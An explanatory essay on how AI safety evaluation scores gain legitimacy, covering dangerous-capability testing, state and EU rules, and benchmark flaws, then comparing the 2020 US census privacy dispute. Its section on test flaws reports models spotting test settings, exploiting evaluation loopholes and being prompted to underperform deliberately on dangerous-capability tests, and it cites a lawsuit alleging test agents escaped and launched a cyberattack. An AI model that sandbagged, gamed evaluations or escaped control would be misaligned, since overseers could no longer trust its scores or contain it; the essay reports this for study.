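# How AI safety evaluation scores gain and lose legitimacy, with lessons from disputes over official statistics

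## What AI safety scores are and what makes a number legitimate

An AI safety score is a published number meant to show how dangerous an AI model is, or how well its developer controls that danger. Some scores are plain percentages, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Others compare groups of people, such as novices who plan a dangerous experiment with a model's help and those who plan it without. Developers produce many of these scores, usually before they release a model. Government institutes, universities and private testing organisations also produce them.

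Safety scores matter because a developer may delay a model or add safeguards in response to them, and a regulator may demand more evidence. Most people affected by these decisions cannot rerun the test. Here, a score is legitimate if people accept it as a fair basis for decisions, including people whom the decision goes against. These include a company that has to postpone a product and a member of the public who has to live with a model that somebody else has judged safe enough.

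### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Anthropic ran one on its model Claude Opus 4 and reported it when releasing the model in May 2025.

Evaluators first choose a threat, which consists of a severe harm and a plausible route by which a model could contribute to it. Anthropic chose the acquisition of a biological weapon. California's legislators later wrote a comparable choice into law. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control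 of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Similarly, evaluators design many of their tests to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose stand-in tasks. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Removing them let the trial measure what the model could do if they failed. Graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

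A score cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable until someone sets a threshold. Anthropic had estimated, from rough modelling with a biodefence expert, that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result was just under 2.8 times. Anthropic still concluded that it could not rule out the danger, and it released the model under stricter safeguards than any earlier model had. Other companies made similar decisions that year. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several 2025 releases with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

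The company's decision rested on judgment as well as arithmetic, because the groups were small, a written plan is very different from laboratory work, and the thresholds were estimates. This time the company chose to err towards caution, but outsiders have little assurance that it would do the same if caution required a greater sacrifice.

### Where the scores carry weight

Developers first gave such scores a formal role in their own safety frameworks. These documents set out in advance which capabilities a company considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such frameworks were still voluntary when the report appeared, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of them law.

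The European Union's AI Act relies on technical tests in several places. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) identifies examples including the accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and the classification of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the act, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models commit to evaluating them and sending a report to the EU's AI Office before release. They also commit to bringing in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the act binds providers whether or not they sign. Under the act's original timetable,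 the Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, though they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but does not have to use one, and the law does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark.

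New York's law is worded much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, soon after a presidential order that aimed to block such state AI rules (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, 2025). Legislators then replaced the original text. The new version gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also creates a dedicated office funded by developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration, and the attorney general announced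 an enforcement unit in November. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The California and New York statutes make a company's account of its own tests a public statement with legal consequences, but they leave the tests to the company. Older laws can also apply to claims about testing. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had launched during internal testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

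Governments have begun to test models directly. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The US centre has voluntary testing arrangements with five major developers, and a presidential order of June 2026 established a voluntary federal framework for testing frontier models. New York announced its own research centre in November 2026. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, reports that the centre will check companies' work rather than rely on their word.

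### Validity, trust and legitimacy

Validity, trust and legitimacy are easy to confuse, but a number can have any one of them without the other two. Validity is how well the number measures what people say it measures. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the number, or on whoever produced it, without checking. Legitimacy, as above, concerns whether people accept the number as a fair basis for decisions.

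The 1920 US census was valid but lacked the other elements of legitimacy, at least among those who stood to lose by it. It was the first to find that most Americans lived in urban areas, and the 1930 count confirmed the shift. Rural members of Congress objected that a January count had missed farm workers and that the war had drawn people to the cities only temporarily. Congress never used the 1920 figures to reapportion the House of Representatives, so the old distribution of seats lasted until after the 1930 census.

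People in AI research often trust scores that are not valid. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Readers had no obvious reason to doubt its score. Researchers then found that the model was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When they removed the images with drains, performance dropped by more than 20 percent. Nobody has to act on a research score like this, so the question of its legitimacy had not yet come up.

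A voting age of 18 shows that a number can be legitimate without reporting a finding that people trust. Hardly anyone thinks it measures political maturity, but most 17-year-olds accept it because the line is public and the same for everyone. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state AI laws works in a similar way. It measures the size of a training run, and Eriksson and colleagues point to newer techniques that yield more capability from less training, which weakens its connection with danger. California requires a yearly review of the definition for this sort of reason. The reviewers must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify the answer, which are tests of a fair rule more than of an accurate measurement.

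### Why institutions turn to numerical rules

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, is the best-known account of how numbers acquire public authority. Porter argued that much of the pressure to quantify in government came from outside the professions that adopted it, and not only from the success of quantification in the natural sciences. He described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Officials and experts whose judgment others distrust turn to explicit, uniform rules of calculation because a rule appears to leave no room for favouritism or self-interest.

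The argument rests on comparisons between strong and weak professions. British actuaries in the 1850s told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's view of whether an insurance company was sound, and they had enough social standing for that answer to be accepted. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less protection. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and the Corps at first applied the test with some freedom. After railways, electric utilities and rival agencies began to attack its projects, cost-benefit analysis became a set of uniform procedures that an opponent could inspect.

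AI regulation fits this pattern fairly well. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but say that some developers' reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". So far they have standardised only the disclosure, and each developer still sets its own danger thresholds. If Porter is right, demands for common tests and pass marks should grow as distrust of the developers grows. Porter also warned that a rule simple enough for outsiders to police may discard much of what a skilled insider knows, and that a measure can be adopted because it is uniform, whether or not it is accurate. These drawbacks could be serious for AI, given the condition of the tests that regulators might standardise.

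### What is wrong with the tests

Many AI tests are benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of questions or tasks with a metric that reduces a model's answers to a score. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine overlapping groups. Most of these involve weak validity. Many benchmarks never define what they measure. A study of four widely used fairness tests found that they left terms such as "stereotype" undefined. Professional exams favour what language models are good at, and bar exam questions differ from a lawyer's daily work. Several popular safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general ability, so a developer can present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

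A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems that a competition site had classed as easy. It regularly solved problems added before September 5, 2021, but none added later, which suggests memorisation. A 2024 study of 30 models found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for nine. Outsiders often lack the means to check for such flaws. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and at most ten used repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

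Safety benchmarks have a further difficulty, because risk depends on how often a harm occurs and how bad it is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 of them. They found that 81 percent test only for risks that the designers had specified in advance, and that 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. The paper proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real use:

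exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hateful ones about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of test requests the model did not refuse gives an estimated exposure of roughly 1 query in 91,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal scores. The method deserves more confidence than the paper's worked figures, because the printed results for two other categories, violence and sexual content, do not follow from the printed inputs. The formula also does not capture severity, which needs a separate judgment.

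Besides these faults, models increasingly behave differently in tests than they do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers could also deliberately make a model score low. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The experiment showed that such underperformance is possible, but it is not evidence that any company has done this to avoid regulation. It does undermine the usual assumption that a low score on a dangerous-capability test means the model lacks the capability.

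Test results can also err in the other direction, when a model scores well and then disappoints in ordinary use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* attributes these failures to inflated scores and to test environments that differ from real ones. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks cannot currently be the main basis for the assurances policymakers want. They see a greater need for standard ways of judging which benchmarks deserve trust than for standardising the benchmarks themselves.

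Government statisticians have worked on that problem for much longer. An official statistic is a figure that a government body produces under rules on method, independence and confidentiality. Official statistics resemble dangerous-capability scores in three ways: they can determine who gains and who loses, few of the people they affect can recalculate them, and their producers often have good reason to keep some of the underlying evidence secret. Disputes over official figures, especially the one over confidentiality in the 2020 US census, have left a detailed public record of who objected, what they could check and what the agencies withheld.

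## How the 2020 census protected confidentiality and what it cost in accuracy

The US Census Bureau is legally required both to publish detailed population counts and to keep every person's answers confidential, and these duties conflict. The counts determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. States also use them to redraw voting districts, and the federal government uses them to allocate at least $675 billion a year. Both duties come from Title 13 of the US Code, enacted in 1954. Section 141 requires the counts, and Section 9 forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would reveal what a particular person or business reported.

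Bureau employees swear a lifelong oath to protect the data and face fines and imprisonment if they break it, as the technology researcher danah boyd (2019) explains in *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census*. Individual records stay closed for 72 years. Confidentiality also helps accuracy, since people who distrust the Bureau may not answer. Some have reason to distrust it, because officials received data from the 1940 census during the Second World War to help them locate Japanese Americans.

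A reader can work out a person's record from a published table even if every employee keeps an oath not to leak records. The smallest census area, the block, sometimes has only one resident, and a table of that block's population by age and race reveals that person's age and race. Statistical agencies therefore use disclosure avoidance, a set of methods that stop published statistics from revealing facts about an identifiable person.

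### Suppression and swapping

The Bureau's older methods included suppression, which leaves risky cells of a table blank. Suppression must also blank some harmless cells, or readers could recover the missing values by subtraction. Even then, someone who knows one hidden value from another source may be able to work out many of the others. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) lists this weakness among the Bureau staff's reasons for changing methods.

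For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It exchanged the records of some households, especially unusual ones, with those of households elsewhere, and made its tables from the altered file. The Bureau kept the swapping rate and the detailed rules secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection. Researchers therefore could not calculate how much error swapping added, and most ignored the error.

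The Bureau considered even the swapped file of 2010 too sensitive to release in full. When it published individual records from that file, it released only a 10 percent sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It set no such limits on tables, and published more than 150 billion statistics from the same file, many of them for single blocks, because it assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them enough.

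### The reconstruction experiment

Researchers at the Bureau and elsewhere tested that assumption by trying to reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the work. Its simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with only one resident. One table shows that the resident was white, a second that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his full record.

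Reconstructing larger blocks takes a computer. Each published count acts as an equation that the unknown records must satisfy, and standard optimisation software searches for a set of records that satisfies them all. The researchers used 34 sets of tables and recovered each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were sorted into 38 groups. An outsider could therefore be certain that the reconstructed records for those blocks matched the swapped file, without seeing the file.

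These records had no names, so in the second stage the researchers played an attacker with a separate list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They matched the list to the reconstructed records by block, sex and age, and added the race and ethnicity from the reconstruction. Then they checked the results against the real census answers. With lists that marketing companies had sold around 2010, they confirmed 52 million matches. With the Bureau's own names, addresses and ages, the best list an attacker could have, they confirmed about 179 million, or 58 percent of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave both figures in an April 2021 court declaration, reported in *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (The Census Project, 2021). The later paper revised them to 68 million and 209 million.

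The lower figure is more realistic, but an attacker with the commercial lists would have made 166 million matches, of which only 41 percent were right. The attacker would usually have needed further information to tell which matches were correct.

The re-identification totals also came after the decision they were later used to defend. The Bureau concluded in 2017 that its older methods could not protect the next census, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). In slides from July 2018, the Bureau acknowledged that reconstruction was possible but described the risk of re-identification as small. It released its first large totals in 2019.

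### How much an attacker could have guessed

Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". A 2021 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*, contrasts that description with the main objection to the results. The population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper pointed out that the Bureau had reported its matches without a baseline. Chance alone would produce a great many matches, because neighbours often share a race and ethnicity, and many blocks contain somebody of any given sex and approximate age.

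The Bureau's researchers later ran such a baseline, and its headline totals supported the critics. The baseline ignored the reconstruction and assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block. Using the commercial lists, it was right for 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. Using the Bureau's own list, it was right for 205 million, compared with 209 million for the reconstruction.

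Abowd and colleagues reply that the totals mix two kinds of inference. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone could use that figure to guess that a given resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never returned her form. On this view, a breach occurs only when an attacker learns something *because* the person's own answer went into the tables.

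The researchers isolated such cases by looking at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block and who had no one else of their sex and age group there. They kept only the blocks with a single possible reconstruction, which left 3.4 million people. Using the Bureau's own list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and gave the correct race and ethnicity about 95 percent of the time. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5 percent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right 20 percent of the time.

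This is good evidence of a real leak, though it exposed far fewer than 179 million people. The attack correctly exposed about 2.3 million members of this group with the best possible list, and 560,000 with the commercial ones. Other people were at some risk too. The attack was right more than half the time for the 24 million people who differed from the majority in blocks of fewer than 100 residents. The researchers add that additional tables could have revealed more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or a child's adoption, but they did not attempt this.

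Two other objections had mixed success. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so no single one proves anything. That is wrong for the 97 million people in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Other blocks have more than one, but across the whole country no more than about a fifth of the records could differ between two valid reconstructions. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, showed that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity even more precisely from data with the new protections. If accurate guesses counted as a breach, the new method would fail too, so the Bureau's case depends on accepting its narrower definition.

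### Differential privacy and epsilon

That narrower definition is the idea behind differential privacy, the form of noise infusion that the Bureau adopted for 2020 and that a 2026 order later banned. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an agency publishes. Suppose that D and D′ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and that A is a procedure that adds random noise before it produces a result. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results O,

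Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

The two databases are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy-loss budget. When ε is zero, the results have the same probabilities whatever the person answered, which protects the person completely but makes the statistics useless. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) gives the example of ε = 0.1, at which including someone's data can make a given result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. Each further release of statistics uses up more of the budget.

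The limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how much computing power they have. It applies to relative risk, meaning how much the published data can add to an attacker's knowledge, and does not give the overall probability that someone will discover a person's race. Unlike with swapping, an agency can publish the whole procedure, including epsilon, as long as it keeps the random draws secret.

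The cost in accuracy follows directly. One person can change a simple count by at most one, and a common way to protect such a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The average size of the error is then

average error = 1 / ε

Halving epsilon doubles the error. An error of two people is trivial in a county and serious in a block of ten.

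### From the nation down to the block

If the Bureau had added noise only to the block counts and summed them to get every larger total, the errors would have accumulated. In an example from Abowd and colleagues' paper on the new system, noise with a variance of 1 in each of 5.9 million blocks gives the national total a variance of 5.9 million, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. If the Bureau instead splits the same privacy budget equally among six geographic levels and measures each one separately, every measurement has a variance of 6, or a typical error of about 2.4 people. This makes the counts less accurate for most blocks but far more accurate for nearly all larger areas.

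The TopDown algorithm is built on this second approach. For the redistricting data, it worked as follows.

1. The Bureau turned its confidential file into a huge table of counts. Each block had 2,016 cells, one for every combination of housing type, voting age, Hispanic origin and race.
2. It took noisy measurements for the nation, states, counties, tracts (which contain a few thousand people), block groups and blocks. These covered total population as well as more detailed breakdowns.
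3. It exempted a few figures from noise. The most important were the state population totals, which determine seats in the House. The others were the number of housing units in each block and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories.
4. It post-processed the measurements, starting with the nation. Software found the table that best fitted the noisy national measurements without any negative numbers, then rounded it to whole people. The software repeated this for the states, whose tables had to add up to the national one, and so on down to the blocks.
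5. It converted the finished block tables into artificial individual records and produced the published statistics from those.

Post-processing does not weaken differential privacy, because it works only on results that already contain noise. The exempt figures, however, lie outside the mathematical guarantee, and *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the algorithm's effects on redistricting, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood.

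### The final budget

A Bureau committee set the privacy-loss budget in June 2021, after public comment on a series of trial releases that applied the system to 2010 data. Bureau staff had looked for the smallest budget that would keep the data fit for drawing voting districts. Their main target was that, in areas with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the original figure at least 95 percent of the time. The committee approved a much larger budget than this target required, partly to satisfy people who used the data for other purposes.

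The production system used discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole-number values and produces extreme errors less often than Laplace-type noise. Its budget is easier to track with a related measure, rho (ρ). The committee allowed ρ = 2.56 for data on persons and 0.07 for housing units. A standard formula converts these to epsilon, with a small allowance δ for the chance that the limit does not hold:

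ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, this conversion gives an ε of about 17.9 for persons and 2.6 for housing units. The usually quoted figures, 17.14 and 2.47, are slightly lower and roughly match a tighter conversion.

These limits are weak by the standards of the theory. At ε = 17.14, one person's record could in principle make a result almost 28 million times as likely. *Harnessing the Known Unknowns*, the introduction by Gong, Groshen and Vadhan to a journal issue on the census, quotes the economist Ori Heffetz, who argued that the Bureau's privacy standards were insufficient from a technical point of view.

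The total overstates the risk, though, because it describes a worst case across every measurement at once. Between the April 2021 trial and the final version, the Bureau more than doubled the budget for persons but cut the share for block-level measurements from about half to 4 percent. An attacker trying to find out which block somebody lives in would therefore learn less from the final version than from the trial.

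The Bureau's researchers also repeated their attack on 2010 data protected with the 2020 methods. For the 3.4 million most exposed people, the share of matches with the right race and ethnicity fell from 95 percent to 22 percent, close to what proportional guessing achieves. When 5 percent of households were swapped instead, the share was 97 percent, and when half were swapped, it was 78 percent. These results support the Bureau's choice better than the value of epsilon does, although they test only one kind of attack.

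### Why empty blocks gained people

Random noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but post-processing can introduce a bias. Suppose the Bureau protects block populations with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The noise then has a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. For an empty block, half the noisy results are negative and half are positive, and the positive ones average 2. If the Bureau sets the negative results to zero, the average becomes

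½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

Each empty block gains one person on average, so a county with 100 empty blocks gains about 100 people who do not exist. If its other ten blocks have 50 residents each and the county total must stay at 500, the adjustment has to remove 100 people. Taking them evenly from the inhabited blocks would reduce each from 50 to 40.

The real algorithm was more sophisticated and used Gaussian noise, but the bias remained. When the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data, blocks that had housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average. Half of the blocks with 1,000 or more residents lost at least 26. The bias also varied with racial diversity. The most diverse fifth of blocks lost 1.7 people on average, while the least diverse two-fifths gained about 1.6. This is likely because a block where nearly everyone belongs to one group has more empty racial categories to fill.

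The Bureau reduced the problem at higher levels by fitting total populations before the details. In tracts, the average bias was below a tenth of a person at every level of diversity.

### Errors by level of geography

Abowd and colleagues measured the errors from the final settings by comparing protected 2010 data with the confidential file. That file contains its own mistakes and estimates, and the dispute later grew to include whether such a file should be treated as the ground truth.

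| Area | Average error in total population | Errors in 63 racial categories, added together |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0 | 698 |
| State | 0 | 393 |
| County | 1.8 | 126 |
| Tract | 1.9 | 35 |
| Block group | 16.0 | 41 |
| Block | 4.9 | 8 |

The zeros reflect the fixed state totals. For other areas, the error depends largely on how much of the budget the Bureau spent on them. If a measurement receives a share s of the budget, the variance of its noise is

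σ² = 1 / (ρ × s)

County population totals received about 8 percent of the budget for persons. This gives a variance of 4.7 and an average error of about 1.7 people, which almost exactly matches the test result. Under the same formula, halving the typical error takes four times the budget.

Block groups are an exception to the general pattern. The algorithm redrew them internally to make figures for towns and American Indian areas more accurate. This made figures for the official block groups less accurate, because their boundaries differ from the redrawn ones.

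An error of five people is about a tenth of an average block's population. Simulations suggest that repeating the 2010 census under the same conditions would have changed a block's count by 1.5 people on average, and that missing or double-counting people put a typical block's count off by about 5.4. The noise therefore added substantially to the existing error in blocks. In counties it was negligible, at 1.8 people compared with 117 from repeating the count and 964 from people missed or counted twice. The final settings met the redistricting target in towns with as few as 200 people.

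The Bureau published the production code and all its settings in September 2021, so outsiders could examine the method in a way they never could with swapping. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, Lin and Slavković stress that standard analyses may no longer be valid once an agency has altered the data, unless the analyst accounts for the alteration. Analysts can now do this in principle because they know the noise distribution, but the published counts also contain errors from post-processing, which have no simple formula and depend on the confidential data.

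Swapping had also reduced accuracy somewhat to protect privacy and had favoured some statistics over others, but few people outside the Bureau could see how. As Gong and colleagues observe, users who had treated census figures as exact now had to negotiate with the Bureau, and with one another, over which figures would be accurate.

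## How data users, researchers and courts contested the census method

The negotiation started badly in July 2018, when the Census Bureau published *Soliciting Feedback From Users on 2020 Census Data Products* in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices. The Bureau asked people which census tables they used, for what purpose, for how small an area and with how much funding at stake. It warned that it might publish less detail than before to better protect confidentiality. The notice did not mention differential privacy or noise, and the Bureau told people not to comment on the redistricting data, which later became the centre of the dispute.

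By then the Bureau had largely settled on its method. Internal discussions began in 2016, according to *Equitable differential privacy*, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) dates the first public announcement to September 2017. John Abowd explained the new approach in a blog post a month after the notice, and in *John Abowd of the Census Bureau Calls for Response* (2018) he called it "imperative" that sophisticated data users reply. The Bureau reopened the comment period in October 2018. In an appeal preserved in CSDE's *Respond to Federal Register Notice Regarding Use of Census Bureau Data Products* (2018), IPUMS, a project that supplies census records to researchers, urged them to use the extra time and warned of a "significant danger" in the plan.

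The fullest account of what followed is *Differential Perspectives* (2022), by danah boyd, who observed the Bureau from inside during these years, and the computer scientist Jayshree Sarathy. They report that the Bureau's scientists expected users to welcome more openness about the limits of the data. The scientists wanted to know which tables mattered most so that they could design the system around them. Users said they needed all the data, and hundreds signed a letter of protest. Many could not believe the Bureau meant to alter the figures, and seemed unaware that it had been doing so since 1990.

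### Demonstration data and the 2019 workshop

The Bureau published its code, but most users wanted to see how the system would change figures they knew. In October 2019 it released the first set of demonstration data, made by running the 2010 census records through a trial version of the 2020 system. Four more sets followed, the last in April 2021.

In December 2019 the Committee on National Statistics, a scientific advisory body, held a workshop at the Bureau's request so that data users could compare their findings. Users reported problems with small areas and small population groups, implausible changes in counts over time, and bias from post-processing. Abdu, Chambers and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (2024) that the Bureau itself called the distortions from post-processing unacceptable and changed the structure of the system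 to reduce them.

Although the workshop worked as a technical review, boyd and Sarathy report that many participants left angry and distrustful. They had come to find out whether they could still do their jobs with the 2020 data, and they did not see themselves as the government's software testers. The Bureau responded with working groups, webinars, newsletters and an outside review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, but relations kept getting worse.

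The Bureau also held consultation sessions with tribal leaders, who had particular reason to worry because many tribal areas have few residents. The National Congress of American Indians asked the Bureau to publish state-level figures for tribal areas without noise, but it refused. In 2022 the organisation complained that the sessions had not been meaningful consultation because they were too technical for a lay audience.

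### What outsiders could compare

The demonstration data had a weakness that better communication could not fix. To measure a method's error, an evaluator needs a ground truth, meaning reference values to measure it against. The Bureau fed its new system the confidential 2010 file, as it stood before swapping. Outsiders had only the published 2010 tables, which came from the swapped file. Let N be a figure from the new system, P the published figure and C the confidential one. Then

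N − P = (N − C) − (P − C)

The first bracket is the error from the new method and the second is the error from swapping. The Bureau could calculate both, but an outsider could calculate only the left-hand side, which mixes them.

Suppose a block had 10 Hispanic residents in the confidential file, swapping had changed the published number to 7, and the new system produced 9. The new method was off by one and the old method by three, but an outsider comparing 7 with 9 would blame the new method for a discrepancy of two people.

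The Bureau made this choice because it wanted to rehearse for 2020, when it would have to process the same kind of file, and to keep the old distortions from influencing its own staff's assessment. Its leaders knew that outsiders would be comparing unlike things, but planned to recheck internally any problem that outsiders reported. Outside evaluators told boyd and Sarathy that nobody had explained this to them, or that they had not understood what it meant.

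After the workshop, the Bureau began to stress that the published 2010 figures were not ground truth. This was correct, but it gave users no better benchmark. It also angered people who had relied on those figures for years with the Bureau's assurance that they could. As they saw it, the Bureau was justifying a new method by discrediting its own earlier work.

This problem does not, however, affect counts of total population and voting-age population. The Bureau swapped households only with others that had the same number of adults and the same number of children, so each block kept both totals. For these counts P equals C, and the comparison gives the exact error of the new method. Swapping could still change a block's counts by race.

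### The redistricting study and its critics

The best-known outside evaluation used the demonstration data of April 2021. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if states drew districts from noisy counts and treated them as exact, as they had always treated census counts. The Harvard team used software that draws many realistic district maps under the usual legal constraints. They ran it on the published 2010 counts and on two versions of the demonstration data, with epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5. The simulations covered seven states and offices ranging from Congress to a school board, with as many as 200,000 maps for a single set of districts.

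The average voting precinct's count was off by 18 people, or about 1 percent, with the larger budget and by 33 people with the smaller one. The new system tended to shift people between areas in a way that made the areas look less racially and politically mixed than they were. In some simulations, this changed the number of districts in which minority groups formed a majority.

The noise also made it impossible to meet the equal-population rule as courts apply it. Most states balance their congressional districts to within one person. Districts that looked equal in the noisy data were often several times further from equality in the original counts, and the problem was worse for small districts, such as state legislative districts.

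The last test concerned predictions of voters' race. In voting-rights cases, experts must show how different racial groups vote, but most states do not record voters' race, so they estimate it from each voter's name and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Kenny and colleagues found these estimates about as accurate overall with the noisy data as with the published data, but many individual predictions changed. When the team reanalysed a lawsuit over school board elections in East Ramapo, New York, they identified fewer minority voters and fewer majority-minority districts using the noisy data.

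The news media reported that Harvard researchers wanted the Bureau to drop its privacy tool, and other researchers objected. Bun and colleagues, who specialise in differential privacy, published a rebuttal titled *Statistical inference is not a privacy violation*. Like the Bureau's researchers, they did not count a prediction from someone's name and neighbours as a breach. In another rebuttal, Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner, who also worked on redistricting, criticised the use of the published 2010 data as a benchmark. According to boyd and Sarathy, Bun and colleagues made the same criticism.

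Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022). They conceded that some language in their first version had been too strong. They also said that boyd and Sarathy had misdescribed Bun's rebuttal, which was about the meaning of privacy rather than ground truth. The rebuttal's title supports their reading.

The team gave two answers to the objection about its benchmark. First, it had set out to compare results under an old policy with results under a new one, which does not require knowing the true population. Second, its tests of equal population used only total counts, which swapping had not changed. The second answer settles the question for those tests, but not for results that depend on the racial make-up of blocks, where swapping could have caused some of the difference. The team had a separate check for its race predictions,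 because North Carolina's public voter file records voters' self-reported race.

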